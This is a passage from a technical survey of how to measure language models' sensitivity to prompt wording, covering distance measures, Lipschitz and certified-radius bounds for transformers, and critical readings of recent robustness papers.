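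The embedding model is usually not the model under test, and two prompts that are close together in one can be far apart in the other. An evaluator with access to the tested model's internals can compare its hidden states directly. The model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so prompts of different lengths produce different numbers of vectors. The evaluator can avoid this mismatch by choosing one layer and using only the last token's hidden state, which depends on the whole prompt. The size of the change is then the distance between the two vectors, $\|h_1 - h_0\|$.

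The measured distance between prompts depends heavily on the layer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared templates with the same meaning on school science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the distance between the templates grew from close to 0 in the earliest layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained pulled images of the same class together through most of its layers.

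Differences in scale may explain part of this contrast. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu rescaled every vector to length 1, and two such vectors are at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this rescaling, and the distance can then grow because the vectors get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same.

The near-zero distances before the first layer can also be misleading. At that point, the last token's vector depends only on that token and, in some models, its position, so two long prompts that both end in "Answer:" can be at distance 0 no matter how much the rest of their text differs. In later layers, the distance reflects style as well as meaning, as Liu and Chu point out.

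### Sorting changes into severity levels

An evaluator can also rank kinds of change by judgment instead of calculating their size. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) defined five levels "ordered by increasing semantic distance": typing errors, synonyms, changes of syntax, full paraphrases, and rambling with irrelevant context. They used the levels to test routers, programs that assign each query to one of several language models, and recorded how often an altered query went to the same model as the original.

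The ranking had almost no relation to the results. On a benchmark with 11 models, the share for a router that used a language model ranged from 58.9% for paraphrases to 61.7% for changes of syntax. The other routers had similarly flat results. This gives no evidence that level 5 is further from the original than level 1 in any way that affects a router. The order is also debatable, because rambling can leave every original word in place, yet it ranks above a complete rewrite.

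Severity levels are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, and the slope of a line through them has no clear meaning. Levels from different families are even harder to compare. Golsefid assigned levels in most families by size in characters, with separate cut-offs for each family, but ranked conflicting instructions by how explicit they were, from words like "perhaps" at level 1 to "Administrator:" at level 5.

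When a language model writes the changes, it may also miss the level that the evaluator asked for. Golsefid therefore measured each change afterwards and used the measured level, so a rewrite requested at level 3 could count as level 2. But measuring surface change won't catch a rewrite that has drifted off the subject. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a user who says they like chatting to a human and asks, "are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human.

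### The smallest possible edit

Text is discrete, so there is a smallest possible change to a prompt. On the character measure, this is inserting a single character, which has a size of $1/(2n+1)$ for a prompt of $n$ characters. For "Tom has 3 apples", that is $1/33$, or about 0.03. Adding a full stop has this size, but so does changing 3 to 30, so even the smallest possible edit can change the correct answer.

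The gap below $1/33$ matters because small changes are usually studied through the slope, which is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in input as the change in input goes to zero. An evaluator can compute that ratio for one inserted character but can't make a smaller edit to check whether the ratio converges. Any neighbourhood smaller than the smallest edit contains only the baseline prompt, so every model is perfectly robust there.

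The limit does exist in embedding space. The model converts each token into a vector before processing it, and a researcher can replace the vector for "has" with one that lies a tenth, a hundredth or a millionth of the way towards the vector for "had". The model can process any of these vectors, and its output has a slope along the path. But the points between the two ends generally don't correspond to any word, so users can't type them.

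### Neighbourhoods in embedding space and real rewordings

Researchers took an early definition of robustness for text from work on images. A classifier $f$ is robust at an input $x$ if its output is the same everywhere within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

For text, $x$ is the list of word vectors. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this kind of robustness is weak evidence of robustness to changes that matter in language.

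Words are discrete, so almost every vector in the neighbourhood corresponds to no word, yet the definition requires the classifier to give the right output for all of them. A classifier that passes is therefore robust to every real word in the neighbourhood. But a classifier can be robust to all of those words and still fail because it misclassifies one vector that nobody could type.

The neighbourhood also contains only word-for-word substitutions. If a film-review classifier is robust around "the movie was good", it may classify "the film was nice" correctly, but this doesn't show how it will classify "an enjoyable thriller", which has a different structure. And the neighbourhood can contain words that should change the output. Many embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do. A classifier that ignored the difference between them would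 be more robust by this definition but less accurate.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose an alternative, semantic robustness. The evaluator applies a linguistic rule to a text, such as negating its verdict, and checks that accuracy on the new texts is at most a small amount $\tau$ lower than on the original. The evaluator measures accuracy against the correct answer for each new text, so a robust classifier must change its output when "good" becomes "not good".

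The argument was tested on small film-review classifiers with about 40,000 parameters. One group was trained normally, and another was trained with a method that kept the output stable within a small box around each word's vector. If stability in the box carried over to language, the second group should have handled negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm much better.

Stable training raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on negated reviews from 38% to between 47% and 50%, depending on the size of the box. This is still no better than guessing between two classes. The training lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks on template-written reviews with mixed sentiment from 47% to about 29%. On a separate collection of real examples with mixed sentiment, fully connected networks scored about 70% with or without stable training.

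Stability in the box gave no reliable protection, as expected from the argument. But the ordinary classifiers failed on negation too, so the failures may be due as much to the models' tiny size as to the definition. BERT, a much larger pretrained model, reached 79% on negation without any stable training. The boxes were also very small, extending at most 0.01 in each direction in a space about 3.17 across, and may have contained no words other than the original.

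Casadio and colleagues tested this more directly. They embedded 3,400 questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and 989 medical questions, and drew a cube around each embedding. They then used a verification program to try to prove that a small classifier gives the same output throughout each cube. Separately, they generated thousands of versions of the questions with typing errors and changed words, and counted how many fell inside a cube.

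| Questions | Distance from centre to face | Cubes with proven constant output | Altered questions inside a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine | 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% |
| Human or machine | 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% |
| Medical | 0.005 | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Medical | 0.05 | 5% | 28.5% |

The program could prove a lot about the small cubes, but they contained almost no real sentences. Only 10 of the 11,209 altered medical questions fell inside one. The larger cubes contained far more real questions, but the program could prove almost nothing about those cubes.

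This supports La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's main claim, at least for small classifiers, but embedding space can still be useful. Casadio and colleagues got more proofs and captured more unseen rewordings when they drew regions around a sentence and its actual rewordings than when they used purely geometric regions. The radius alone poorly described the changes the classifier would be given.

### When the answer should change

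A robustness score usually counts an unchanged output as a success. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, argue that a model should ignore harmless noise but change its answer when an edit changes the task. They took 50 programming problems from LeetCode and altered each in up to ten cumulative steps, using three kinds of edit. The first deleted a tenth of the remaining text at each step. The second replaced an ordinary word with obscure jargon, such as "characters" with "phonemes". The third swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min".

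Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 11,853 programs. Ismailov and Asanova ran each program on the tests for the original problem, so a pass meant that the model had solved the original problem. When the prompt kept its descriptive function name, about 85% of programs passed with deletion, 56% with jargon and 46% with a swapped word. They count the 54% that failed with a swapped word as the model adapting to the new task.

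That 54% is probably too high, because a program can also fail the original tests by being wrong. Between 8% and 15% of programs failed even on the unaltered problems. Some passes may be legitimate, since a correct solution to a reworded problem can still pass the original tests.

A count of edits can overstate a change, as in the deletion result. Replacing the function name with a neutral one lowered the median pass rate from above 85% to 65%, so the name had preserved much of the task's description. Ismailov and Asanova also say the final prompts lost 90% of their text, but deleting a tenth of the remaining text ten times leaves $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the original.

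To measure how far each edit moved the meaning, they combined four quantities:

$$\Delta = 0.40\,E + 0.60\,(1 - B) + 0.40\,C + 0.70\,S$$

$E$ is a distance between sentence embeddings, and $B$ is BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of the two prompts match. $C$ is another model's estimate of the probability that the new prompt contradicts the old one or doesn't follow from it, and $S$ is the average embedding distance between corresponding stretches of text. Ismailov and Asanova describe $\Delta$ as ranging from 0 for identical prompts to 1 for unrelated ones, but the weights add up to 2.1, so $\Delta$ could exceed 1.

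A good measure of semantic shift should be higher when models abandon the old solution. Under jargon, $\Delta$ was instead 0.61 standard deviations lower on average for programs that failed the old tests than for programs that passed, and under swapped words it was 0.40 lower. The main text supports this reading of the sign, but a figure caption gives the opposite one. Models may have treated strange jargon as noise but responded to a plain "min", so the largest measured shifts may have affected their programs least.

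Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish fickle errors, where the output changes although the correct answer doesn't, from obstinate errors, where the correct answer changes but the output doesn't. In tests on logical inference and paraphrase detection, they found that standard training against fickle errors can make a model more prone to obstinate ones.

These errors put a limit on how far a constant output can be correct. Let $a(x)$ be the correct answer to prompt $x$, and let $R^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters it:

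$$R^* = \min\{\, d(x_0, x) : a(x) \neq a(x_0) \,\}$$

Suppose a model answers the baseline prompt correctly and gives the same answer to every prompt changed by at most $\rho$. If $\rho$ is at least $R^*$, at least one of those prompts has a different correct answer, so the model gets it wrong. The model should therefore give the same answer to every prompt only when $\rho$ is below $R^*$. For the apples sentence, $R^*$ is $1/33$ on the character measure, the smallest possible change, so the model should change its answer for at least one prompt within any radius that includes an edit.

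Evaluators get around this by testing only one family of changes at a time, and $R^*$ then depends on the family. Irrelevant context may have no limit, because any amount of truly irrelevant text leaves the correct answer unchanged. Typing noise reaches its limit when it corrupts the numbers. Deletion can reach its limit almost at once: removing "45 of " from the baker's problem leaves a baker who "sells the rolls", and the correct answer drops from 27 to 0 at a size of only 0.03. Further deletions leave a question with no answer, and the model should say so. Golsefid's test includes a family of such questions, for which refusal is the correct response.

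If the target radius $R$ is larger than $R^*$, the original answer key is wrong for some prompts. A curve that stays high past $R^*$ may then come from a model whose answers no longer change when the prompt does.

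## What a Lipschitz assumption allows one to conclude

Evaluators can predict results beyond the tested radius $r$ by assuming Lipschitz continuity, which means that the result never changes by more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. If they knew that amount, they could calculate a guaranteed minimum score at any distance. They almost never know it, and testing more variants can only raise their estimate of it.

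### The definition and the bound

The standard definition, which Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, apply to neural networks, works for any function whose inputs and outputs both have a measure of distance. For the expected result $g$, it requires a number $L$ such that

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\, d(x, x') \quad \text{for all prompts } x \text{ and } x'$$

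The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. It is global because the inequality must hold for every pair of prompts. A local Lipschitz constant only has to satisfy the inequality for pairs of prompts within a stated distance of one point, so it can be much smaller. For example, $x^2$ has no global constant because its slope grows without limit, but its local constant within a distance of 1 from zero is 2.

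Setting $x' = x_0$ gives the bound that matters for extrapolation. The result can't fall by more than $L$ times the distance from the baseline prompt, so

$$g(x) \ge g(x_0) - L\, d(x_0, x)$$

This is only a lower bound. The same inequality gives an upper bound of $g(x_0) + L\,d(x_0, x)$, and the true result can lie anywhere between the two. If the evaluator knows $L$ only for prompts within $r$ of the baseline, these bounds may not hold at the larger target radius $R$.

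### Why testing can't supply the constant

Suppose a model's baseline accuracy is 0.90. An evaluator tests 20 variants at a distance of 0.05, and the worst lowers accuracy by 0.02. The steepest observed slope is $0.02/0.05 = 0.4$. The evaluator uses 0.4 as $L$ and calculates that accuracy at a distance of 0.5 will be at least $0.90 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.70$.

The arithmetic is right, but 0.4 is the steepest slope among the tested pairs, while $L$ is the steepest slope among all pairs. Slopes between untested pairs may be steeper, so the test shows that $L$ is at least 0.4, but calculating the floor requires an upper bound on $L$.

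Suppose one untested variant, also at a distance of 0.05, lowers accuracy by 0.5. Then $L$ is at least $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and with $L = 10$ the floor reaches zero at a distance of 0.09. The table compares the floors for three values of $L$.

| Distance from baseline | Floor if $L = 0.4$ | Floor if $L = 2$ | Floor if $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0 |
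| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The floors in the first column were already wrong inside the tested radius, where the formula gave a floor of 0.88 but the bad variant scored 0.40. If one variant in a thousand is that bad, a random sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including one.

An evaluator could rule out bad variants by testing all of them, but only in very small neighbourhoods. If each character can be replaced by any of the 94 other printable characters, a 16-character sentence such as "Tom has 3 apples" has 1,504 variants with one character replaced and more than a million with two replaced. Even testing every variant would establish $L$ only for the edits tested.

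Chance differences between runs can also raise the observed slope above the true one, so the observed slope is a lower limit on $L$ only if the evaluator allows for sampling error.

Average slopes are more stable, but they don't bound the result for any single prompt. Suppose that 99 of 100 variants at a distance of 0.05 lower accuracy by 0.01 and the last lowers it by 0.5. The average slope is about 0.3, which looks even safer than 0.4, although one variant loses more than half of the baseline accuracy.

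Averaging over items also hides steep changes. On a benchmark of 100 items, the model's answer to the first item might become wrong at a distance of 0.01, the second at 0.02, and so on. Benchmark accuracy would then fall along a nearly straight line with a slope of −1, even though every item switches abruptly from right to wrong.

Assuming that $g$ has a finite Lipschitz constant is also uninformative unless someone can show that the constant is small. On the character measure, the smallest possible change to "Tom has 3 apples" has a size of $1/33$, and $g$ can change by at most 1, so for any model, no slope measured from that baseline can exceed 33. But with $L = 33$ and a baseline of 0.90, the floor reaches zero at a distance of about 0.027, which is less than the size of the smallest possible edit.

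### Chaining local bounds

Local bounds can sometimes reach further than their own radius. Take a path of prompts $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_m$ from the baseline to a distant prompt, and suppose that a local bound $L_i$ covers each step. Adding up the largest possible losses gives

$$g(x_m) \ge g(x_0) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\, d(x_{i-1}, x_i)$$

With ten steps of 0.05 and a Lipschitz bound of 0.4 on each, the total loss is at most 0.2 and the floor is 0.70, as in the first calculation. If one of the ten steps has a bound of 10 instead, the total loss is at most $9 \times 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.68$, and the floor is 0.22. A single global constant of 10 would give a floor of zero, so bounding each step separately is useful when the steep places are rare and the evaluator knows where they are.

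The chain needs a valid upper bound at every step, and a robustness check around the baseline prompt covers at most the first one. Testing more prompts along the path doesn't solve this, because an evaluator who can run the model on all of them can run it on the last one and see the result directly. Chaining helps only if the bounds come from a proof about the model, since a proof can cover prompts that nobody has run. Each prompt on the path must also have a correct answer, or $g$ is undefined there. A path from the baker's problem to a terse keyword query fails this condition if an intermediate prompt leaves out the number of trays.

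On an ordinary measure of distance, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the chained bound is no better than a direct bound with the same constant. Golsefid's character measure doesn't follow this rule. The direct distance from "a" to "b" is 1, but going from "a" to "ab" and then to "b" takes two steps of $1/3$, for a total of $2/3$. An evaluator who chains bounds on that measure has to add up the lengths of the actual steps.

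In embedding space, the path can be a straight line. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) defines the local Lipschitz constant at a point as the largest factor by which the function stretches a vanishingly small change there. The change in output between two points is at most the largest local constant on the line between them multiplied by the line's length. The paper states a version of this result for any connected region, but it strictly requires a convex one, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. In a horseshoe-shaped region, the two tips can be close together while the only path between them inside the region is long, and the function can change a lot along that path. The paper's main bounds aren't affected because they apply to balls, which are convex.

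Most vectors on that line correspond to no words, but the Lipschitz constant must still be large enough to cover any steep slope there. Bounds in embedding space can therefore be much more pessimistic than the model's behaviour on real text justifies.

### Smooth probabilities and sudden changes in the grade

A language model's next-token probabilities vary smoothly with the embeddings, but the grade often doesn't. Suppose the model answers the baker's problem with a single token under greedy decoding. As the prompt moves away from the baseline in embedding space, the probability of "27" falls slowly from 0.52 to 0.48 and that of "72" rises from 0.48 to 0.52. The grade stays at 1 until the two probabilities cross and then drops to 0.

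Smoothness still guarantees something here, as long as the evaluator knows the gap between the two probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the baseline probability of the right answer and $p_2$ that of its closest rival. If neither probability can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the gap can close by at most $2L$ per unit, and the model keeps its answer for every prompt with

$$d(x_0, x) < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2L}$$

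A certified radius is a distance within which a proof guarantees the same output. With $L = 0.4$, an item with a gap of 0.8 has a certified radius of 1, while an item with a gap of 0.04 has a radius of 0.05. Both can still get the same robustness score if the score is based on grades.

If the model samples its answer at random according to the probabilities, $g$ for a one-token answer is the probability of "27", so it is as smooth as that probability. In a long reply, the token probabilities multiply, so small changes in them compound. If a correct solution requires 200 particular tokens and each has a probability of 0.999, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.82. If a perturbation lowers each token's probability to 0.995, the solution's probability falls to about 0.37. Real problems usually allow many correct solutions, which reduces the effect, but a small Lipschitz constant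 for each token's probability doesn't imply a small one for the graded answer.

### What mathematicians have proved about transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which many successive layers update every token's vector. In each layer, a step called self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence. The usual version, dot-product attention, multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and calculates the weights from the dot products of the results. The tokens with the largest products get most of the weight.

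Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily long. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token $i$ is then

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}$$

where $a$ is a learned number. If $x_i = 0$, all $N$ weights are equal, and the output is the plain average of the inputs. Moving $x_i$ slightly away from zero tilts the weights towards some tokens and away from others, and the output moves faster the more spread out those tokens are. The slope of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is exactly $a\,\text{Var}(x) + 1/N$, where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the inputs.

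For three tokens at 0, $s$ and $-s$, with $a = 1$, the slope is $2s^2/3 + 1/3$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, no single $L$ bounds the slope for all inputs.

In a working model, the vectors can't be arbitrarily long. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector before attention. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but Kim and colleagues note that the constant depends on how large the inputs can get.

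Castin and colleagues worked out how the constant depends on the number of tokens $n$. For one unit of attention (a "head") and vectors no longer than $\bar R$, they proved that

$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 \bar R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

$V$ and $A$ are matrices of learned weights, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a fixed $\bar R$, the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Castin and colleagues proved a nearly identical bound for masked attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text.

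The square root comes from many tokens attending to the same one. Suppose that $V$ leaves lengths unchanged and every token gives all its attention to one token. If that token's vector moves by a small distance $\epsilon$, each of the $n$ outputs moves by about $\epsilon$, so the whole sequence moves by about $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$. Castin and colleagues also showed that some inputs reach this rate of growth at realistic lengths, so the general bound cannot be much tighter. Other inputs are far below it. For example, if all the tokens are identical, the local constant is 1 at any length.

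To see where ordinary text falls, they calculated the local constant of individual attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, using passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. They used ten passages for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$. Inputs that they constructed to be difficult produced growth of $\sqrt{n}$. But in the trained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ even on real text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes vectors of a fixed size, because their size in the trained GPT-2 seemed to vary with the length of the passage. The $n^{1/4}$ rate is therefore poorly supported for trained models that generate text, and none of these measurements goes beyond 100 tokens.

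### What follows for long prompts

If the $\sqrt{n}$ rate held from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the bound for one attention layer would grow tenfold, and the distance it could certify would shrink to a tenth. At the $n^{1/4}$ rate, the bound would grow about threefold.

Stacking layers makes this worse. The Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their separate constants, a standard result that Kim and colleagues use. Twelve layers with a constant of 3 each give an overall bound of $3^{12}$, or 531,441. If a longer prompt raised each layer's bound tenfold, the overall bound could grow by a factor of a trillion. The product is usually far larger than the true constant, because the two are equal only if every layer stretches most in exactly the direction in which the previous layer's output moved. But calculating the exact constant is intractable in general,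 even for simpler networks without attention.

The $\sqrt{n}$ factor measures the combined movement of all $n$ output vectors, but the next token depends on the last one, so this result does not show that a model's answers are less stable on long prompts. In the example where every token attends to the same token, the last output vector moves by only $\epsilon$, however long the prompt is. The provable bound does grow with prompt length, so guarantees will be weaker for long prompts than for short ones even if the model behaves equally well on both.

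Another bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the number of tokens, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|\bar R^2}$. From the values that Castin and colleagues report for BERT and GPT-2, the exponent is at least in the hundreds, and $e^{200}$ already has 87 digits. Meyer and colleagues use a bound of this type to argue that a transformer can retain only a limited amount of information from a prompt, however long it is. That theoretical limit is interesting, but a bound this large can't guarantee a useful minimum accuracy.

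The choice of distance can also make the slope look steeper for long prompts, because the character measure counts the same edit as smaller in a longer prompt. If a single wrong digit lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.4, the slope for a prompt of $n$ characters is $0.5n$. That is 8 for a 16-character prompt and 400 for an 800-character one, even though the chance of success falls by the same amount in both cases. An evaluator who applies a slope from short prompts to long ones should therefore count edits directly, or at least keep prompt length fixed.

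### The evidence for smoothness

Several research groups have found that outputs tend to change gradually. These results are encouraging, but each group studied a different input and output, and none measured how accuracy changes with the size of a rewording.

In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) studied versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews and news articles. They changed up to 30 words in the reviews and up to 15 in the articles, and separately added noise to the word embeddings. On average, the classifier's vector of scores shifted "in direct proportion" to the number of replaced words or the size of the noise. They read this as a sign of Lipschitz behaviour on a general scale.

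Their own example shows that an average can obscure large differences between individual changes. They took a news article about Apple recalling batteries, which BERT had classified as science and technology with a probability of 100%, and replaced five words in two different ways. Random replacements lowered the probability to 90%. Replacements chosen by TextFooler, a program that searches for synonyms that mislead a model, led BERT to classify the article as business with a probability of 81%. The probability of the correct class fell by an average of 0.02 per replaced word in the first case and at least 0.16 in the second. By two similarity measures, the TextFooler version was slightly closer to the original than the random one.

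For each set of word replacements, Li and colleagues also tried to find the smallest amount of embedding noise that had the same effect on the model. They increased the noise in small steps and discarded a case if the effect overshot the target by too much. They discarded 8% to 25% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and type of replacement. An overshoot after a small step suggests a steep slope, so the remaining data may make the models look smoother than they were.

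For the cases they kept, the number of replaced words had a rank correlation of only 0.58 to 0.68 with the equivalent amount of noise. A second neural network, trained to predict that amount from the text, reached 0.84 to 0.95, but it did much less well on a new kind of text. When they trained it on news articles and tested it on film reviews, it reached 0.64, hardly better than the 0.635 from counting words.

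Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, needed a smoothness assumption for a different purpose. Their method considers more possible continuations when a model is uncertain about the next token. Their theory assumes that a small change in the next-token probabilities leads to only a limited change in the log-probability of the text that follows. To check this, they added small random noise to the embeddings of 100 prompts from sets of mathematics, programming and science problems, then compared the shift in the next-token probabilities with the change in the log-probability of the original continuation.

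A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of about 0.04, and the paper presents this as strong support for the assumption. But the 95th percentile of the slopes for individual perturbations was about 1.5, so one perturbation in twenty had a slope more than 37 times that of the line. A Lipschitz constant has to be at least as large as the steepest individual slope, which can be above the 95th percentile.

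The assumption takes next-token probabilities as its input, not the prompt, so the measured relationship doesn't show how far a rewording would move those probabilities. Evans and colleagues present a related test of Llama 3.2 3B as evidence of robustness to paraphrasing, but that test also used embedding noise and no actual paraphrases. They warn that the assumption may fail for discontinuous ways of scoring a reply, and right-or-wrong grading is discontinuous.

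Reasoning models might seem likely to magnify small changes, because each step of their reasoning builds on the last. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, analyse this case mathematically. They represent the question by a vector $x$ and the state of the reasoning after step $t$ by a hidden state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x)$, starting from $h_0 = 0$. They assume that

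$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x')\| \le \gamma\,\|h - h'\| + C\,\|x - x'\|$$

The smooth input is thus the embedding of the question together with the previous hidden state, and the smooth output is the next hidden state. Suppose that the question changes by a distance $\delta$. After one step, the hidden state has changed by at most $C\delta$. After two, the limit is $C\delta + \gamma C\delta$, because the first change carries over and the altered question adds another. After $T$ steps it is

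$$C\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1})\,\delta = C\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\,\delta$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the accumulated error never exceeds $C\delta/(1-\gamma)$, however long the reasoning continues, so errors need not grow without limit.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning steps tighten the bound, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Their version of the formula decreases with $T$ only if the first step can change the hidden state by more than $C\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Since the reasoning starts from the same zero state, the first step can change the hidden state by at most $C\delta$. The bound therefore rises with every step towards a limit of $C\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, they estimate $\gamma$ at 0.754, which makes the limit about four times the bound after one step.

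They also assume rather than prove that $\gamma$ is below 1. To support this assumption, they fitted $\gamma$ for four open models on three sets of questions and got values from 0.014 to 0.896. The fit treats the inequality as an equality and finds the value that best matches the data overall, so it describes typical behaviour and can't rule out worse cases.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the bound. They gave each model between 11 and 29 prompts for the same questions and measured how much the final answers varied, on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). Variation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps grew, and levelled off when they told the models to use up to 16 steps. On competition mathematics, variation was 0.475 for the older Llama 2 7B and 0.097 for Qwen3-8B. Longer reasoning may well go with steadier answers, but the Lipschitz argument doesn't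 explain why.

Variation in the answers also rose with the distance between the prompts' embeddings, with a correlation of 0.62 across all models and datasets. Most of the distances were below 0.1, and variation differed widely even among those. The curve flattened above 0.2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the upper limit of the scale. A line fitted to the small distances would have predicted too much variation at the large ones, so extrapolating from small changes can overestimate variation as well as underestimate it.

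### How large a certified radius can be

Certified radii calculated from general bounds tend to be tiny. In the example of twelve layers with a constant of 3 each, an item whose two leading answers are 0.8 apart in probability would have a certified radius of less than a millionth, even if turning the final vector into probabilities stretched nothing further. Verification programs do better on small classifiers, but in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, the regions with the most proofs contained almost no real rewordings. Liu and Chu calculate a different kind of bound from the gradient at the baseline prompt, but it has the error of a linear approximation. A single $L$ also can't describe a model whose hidden states lie in stable regions with sharp boundaries, because the constant has to be large enough for the boundaries.

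A guarantee under edit distance would be easier to interpret, because it would cover every prompt within a given number of edits. It would also have to hold for the most damaging of those edits, so a single bad example limits how strong it can be. TextFooler changed BERT's classification of the Apple article by replacing five words, so no valid certificate for that article could extend beyond four replacements. Mizrahi and colleagues changed one model's accuracy by 77 percentage points by replacing a comma with a colon, so for that model and task, no valid certificate that covers even one edit could have a bound below 77 points.

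A guarantee that the answer stays the same should cover only changes smaller than $R^*$, the size of the smallest change that alters the correct answer, so a larger radius isn't always better. If a problem says "Tom has 3 apples", a single edit to the 3 can change the correct answer. To get a useful guarantee, the evaluator has to restrict it to edits that preserve the meaning, such as typing errors outside the numbers.

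## Linear approximation around the baseline prompt

A Lipschitz bound requires the steepest slope anywhere in a region, which an evaluator can't determine by testing. The slope at the baseline prompt is easier to calculate. A linear approximation starts from the baseline result and assumes that it keeps changing at that rate. This works well close to the baseline, but the error usually grows faster than the distance, and an evaluator can't tell from the slope alone when the error will become too large.

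### The straight line and what it misses

The standard tool is the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives there. The first-order version keeps only the value and the slope. For a function $f$ of a single number,

$$f(x) = f(a) + f'(a)(x - a) + \text{remainder}$$

where $f'(a)$ is the slope at $a$. The remainder is the gap between the straight line and the true curve.

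Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $1/(1+e^{s-3})$ after a change of size $s$. At the baseline, the probability is 0.95 and the slope is −0.045.

| Size of change | Linear approximation | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The approximation is 0.03 too high at size 1 but 0.63 too high at size 6. The baseline is near the ceiling, where the curve is fairly flat, so the slope there does little to predict the steep part at larger sizes.

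The linear approximation is worst when the baseline prompt is the best one nearby. The slope is zero at the top of a smooth curve, so the approximation predicts no loss at any distance. Baseline prompts may often be close to such a peak, because original prompts can be unusually good, as Mizrahi and colleagues found for four OpenAI models.

A hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of one, so the gradient, a vector that lists the slope in each dimension, replaces the single slope. The product $f'(a)(x-a)$ becomes the dot product of the gradient and the displacement, the vector from the old point to the new one.

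### From two prompts to an upper bound

Prompts themselves have no slope, because the smallest edit has a fixed size. Liu and Chu therefore do the calculation with hidden states, in four steps:

1. The model converts the baseline prompt and a variant with the same meaning into hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$ at some layer. The displacement is $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$.
2. The output is $\log \pi(y \mid h)$, the logarithm of the probability that the next token is $y$. For multiple-choice questions, $y$ is the letter of the correct option.
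3. The first-order expansion approximates the change in this log probability as the gradient times the displacement:
$$\Delta \log \pi \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so
$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \, \|\Delta h\|$$

With a gradient of length 0.02 and a displacement of length 4, the bound is 0.08, so the probability of the correct letter can rise or fall by about 8%. But this is a true upper bound only if the remainder is negligible, because step 4 uses the approximation from step 3.

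Step 4 also discards the direction of the displacement. The dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and two random directions in 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine around 0.02. For a random displacement, the bound would be roughly 50 times the change the linear approximation predicts. Real displacements aren't random, so the gap may be smaller, but a high bound is still weak evidence that the output will change much.

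### What Liu and Chu measured

Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each question into the 12 templates of Zhuo and colleagues. For some comparisons they added 500 open-ended instructions.

The gradient was generally smaller in later layers than in early ones, but displacement grew enough to outweigh this, reaching about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B. The bound therefore rose across the layers of every model instead of approaching zero, which is the paper's explanation for sensitivity to wording.

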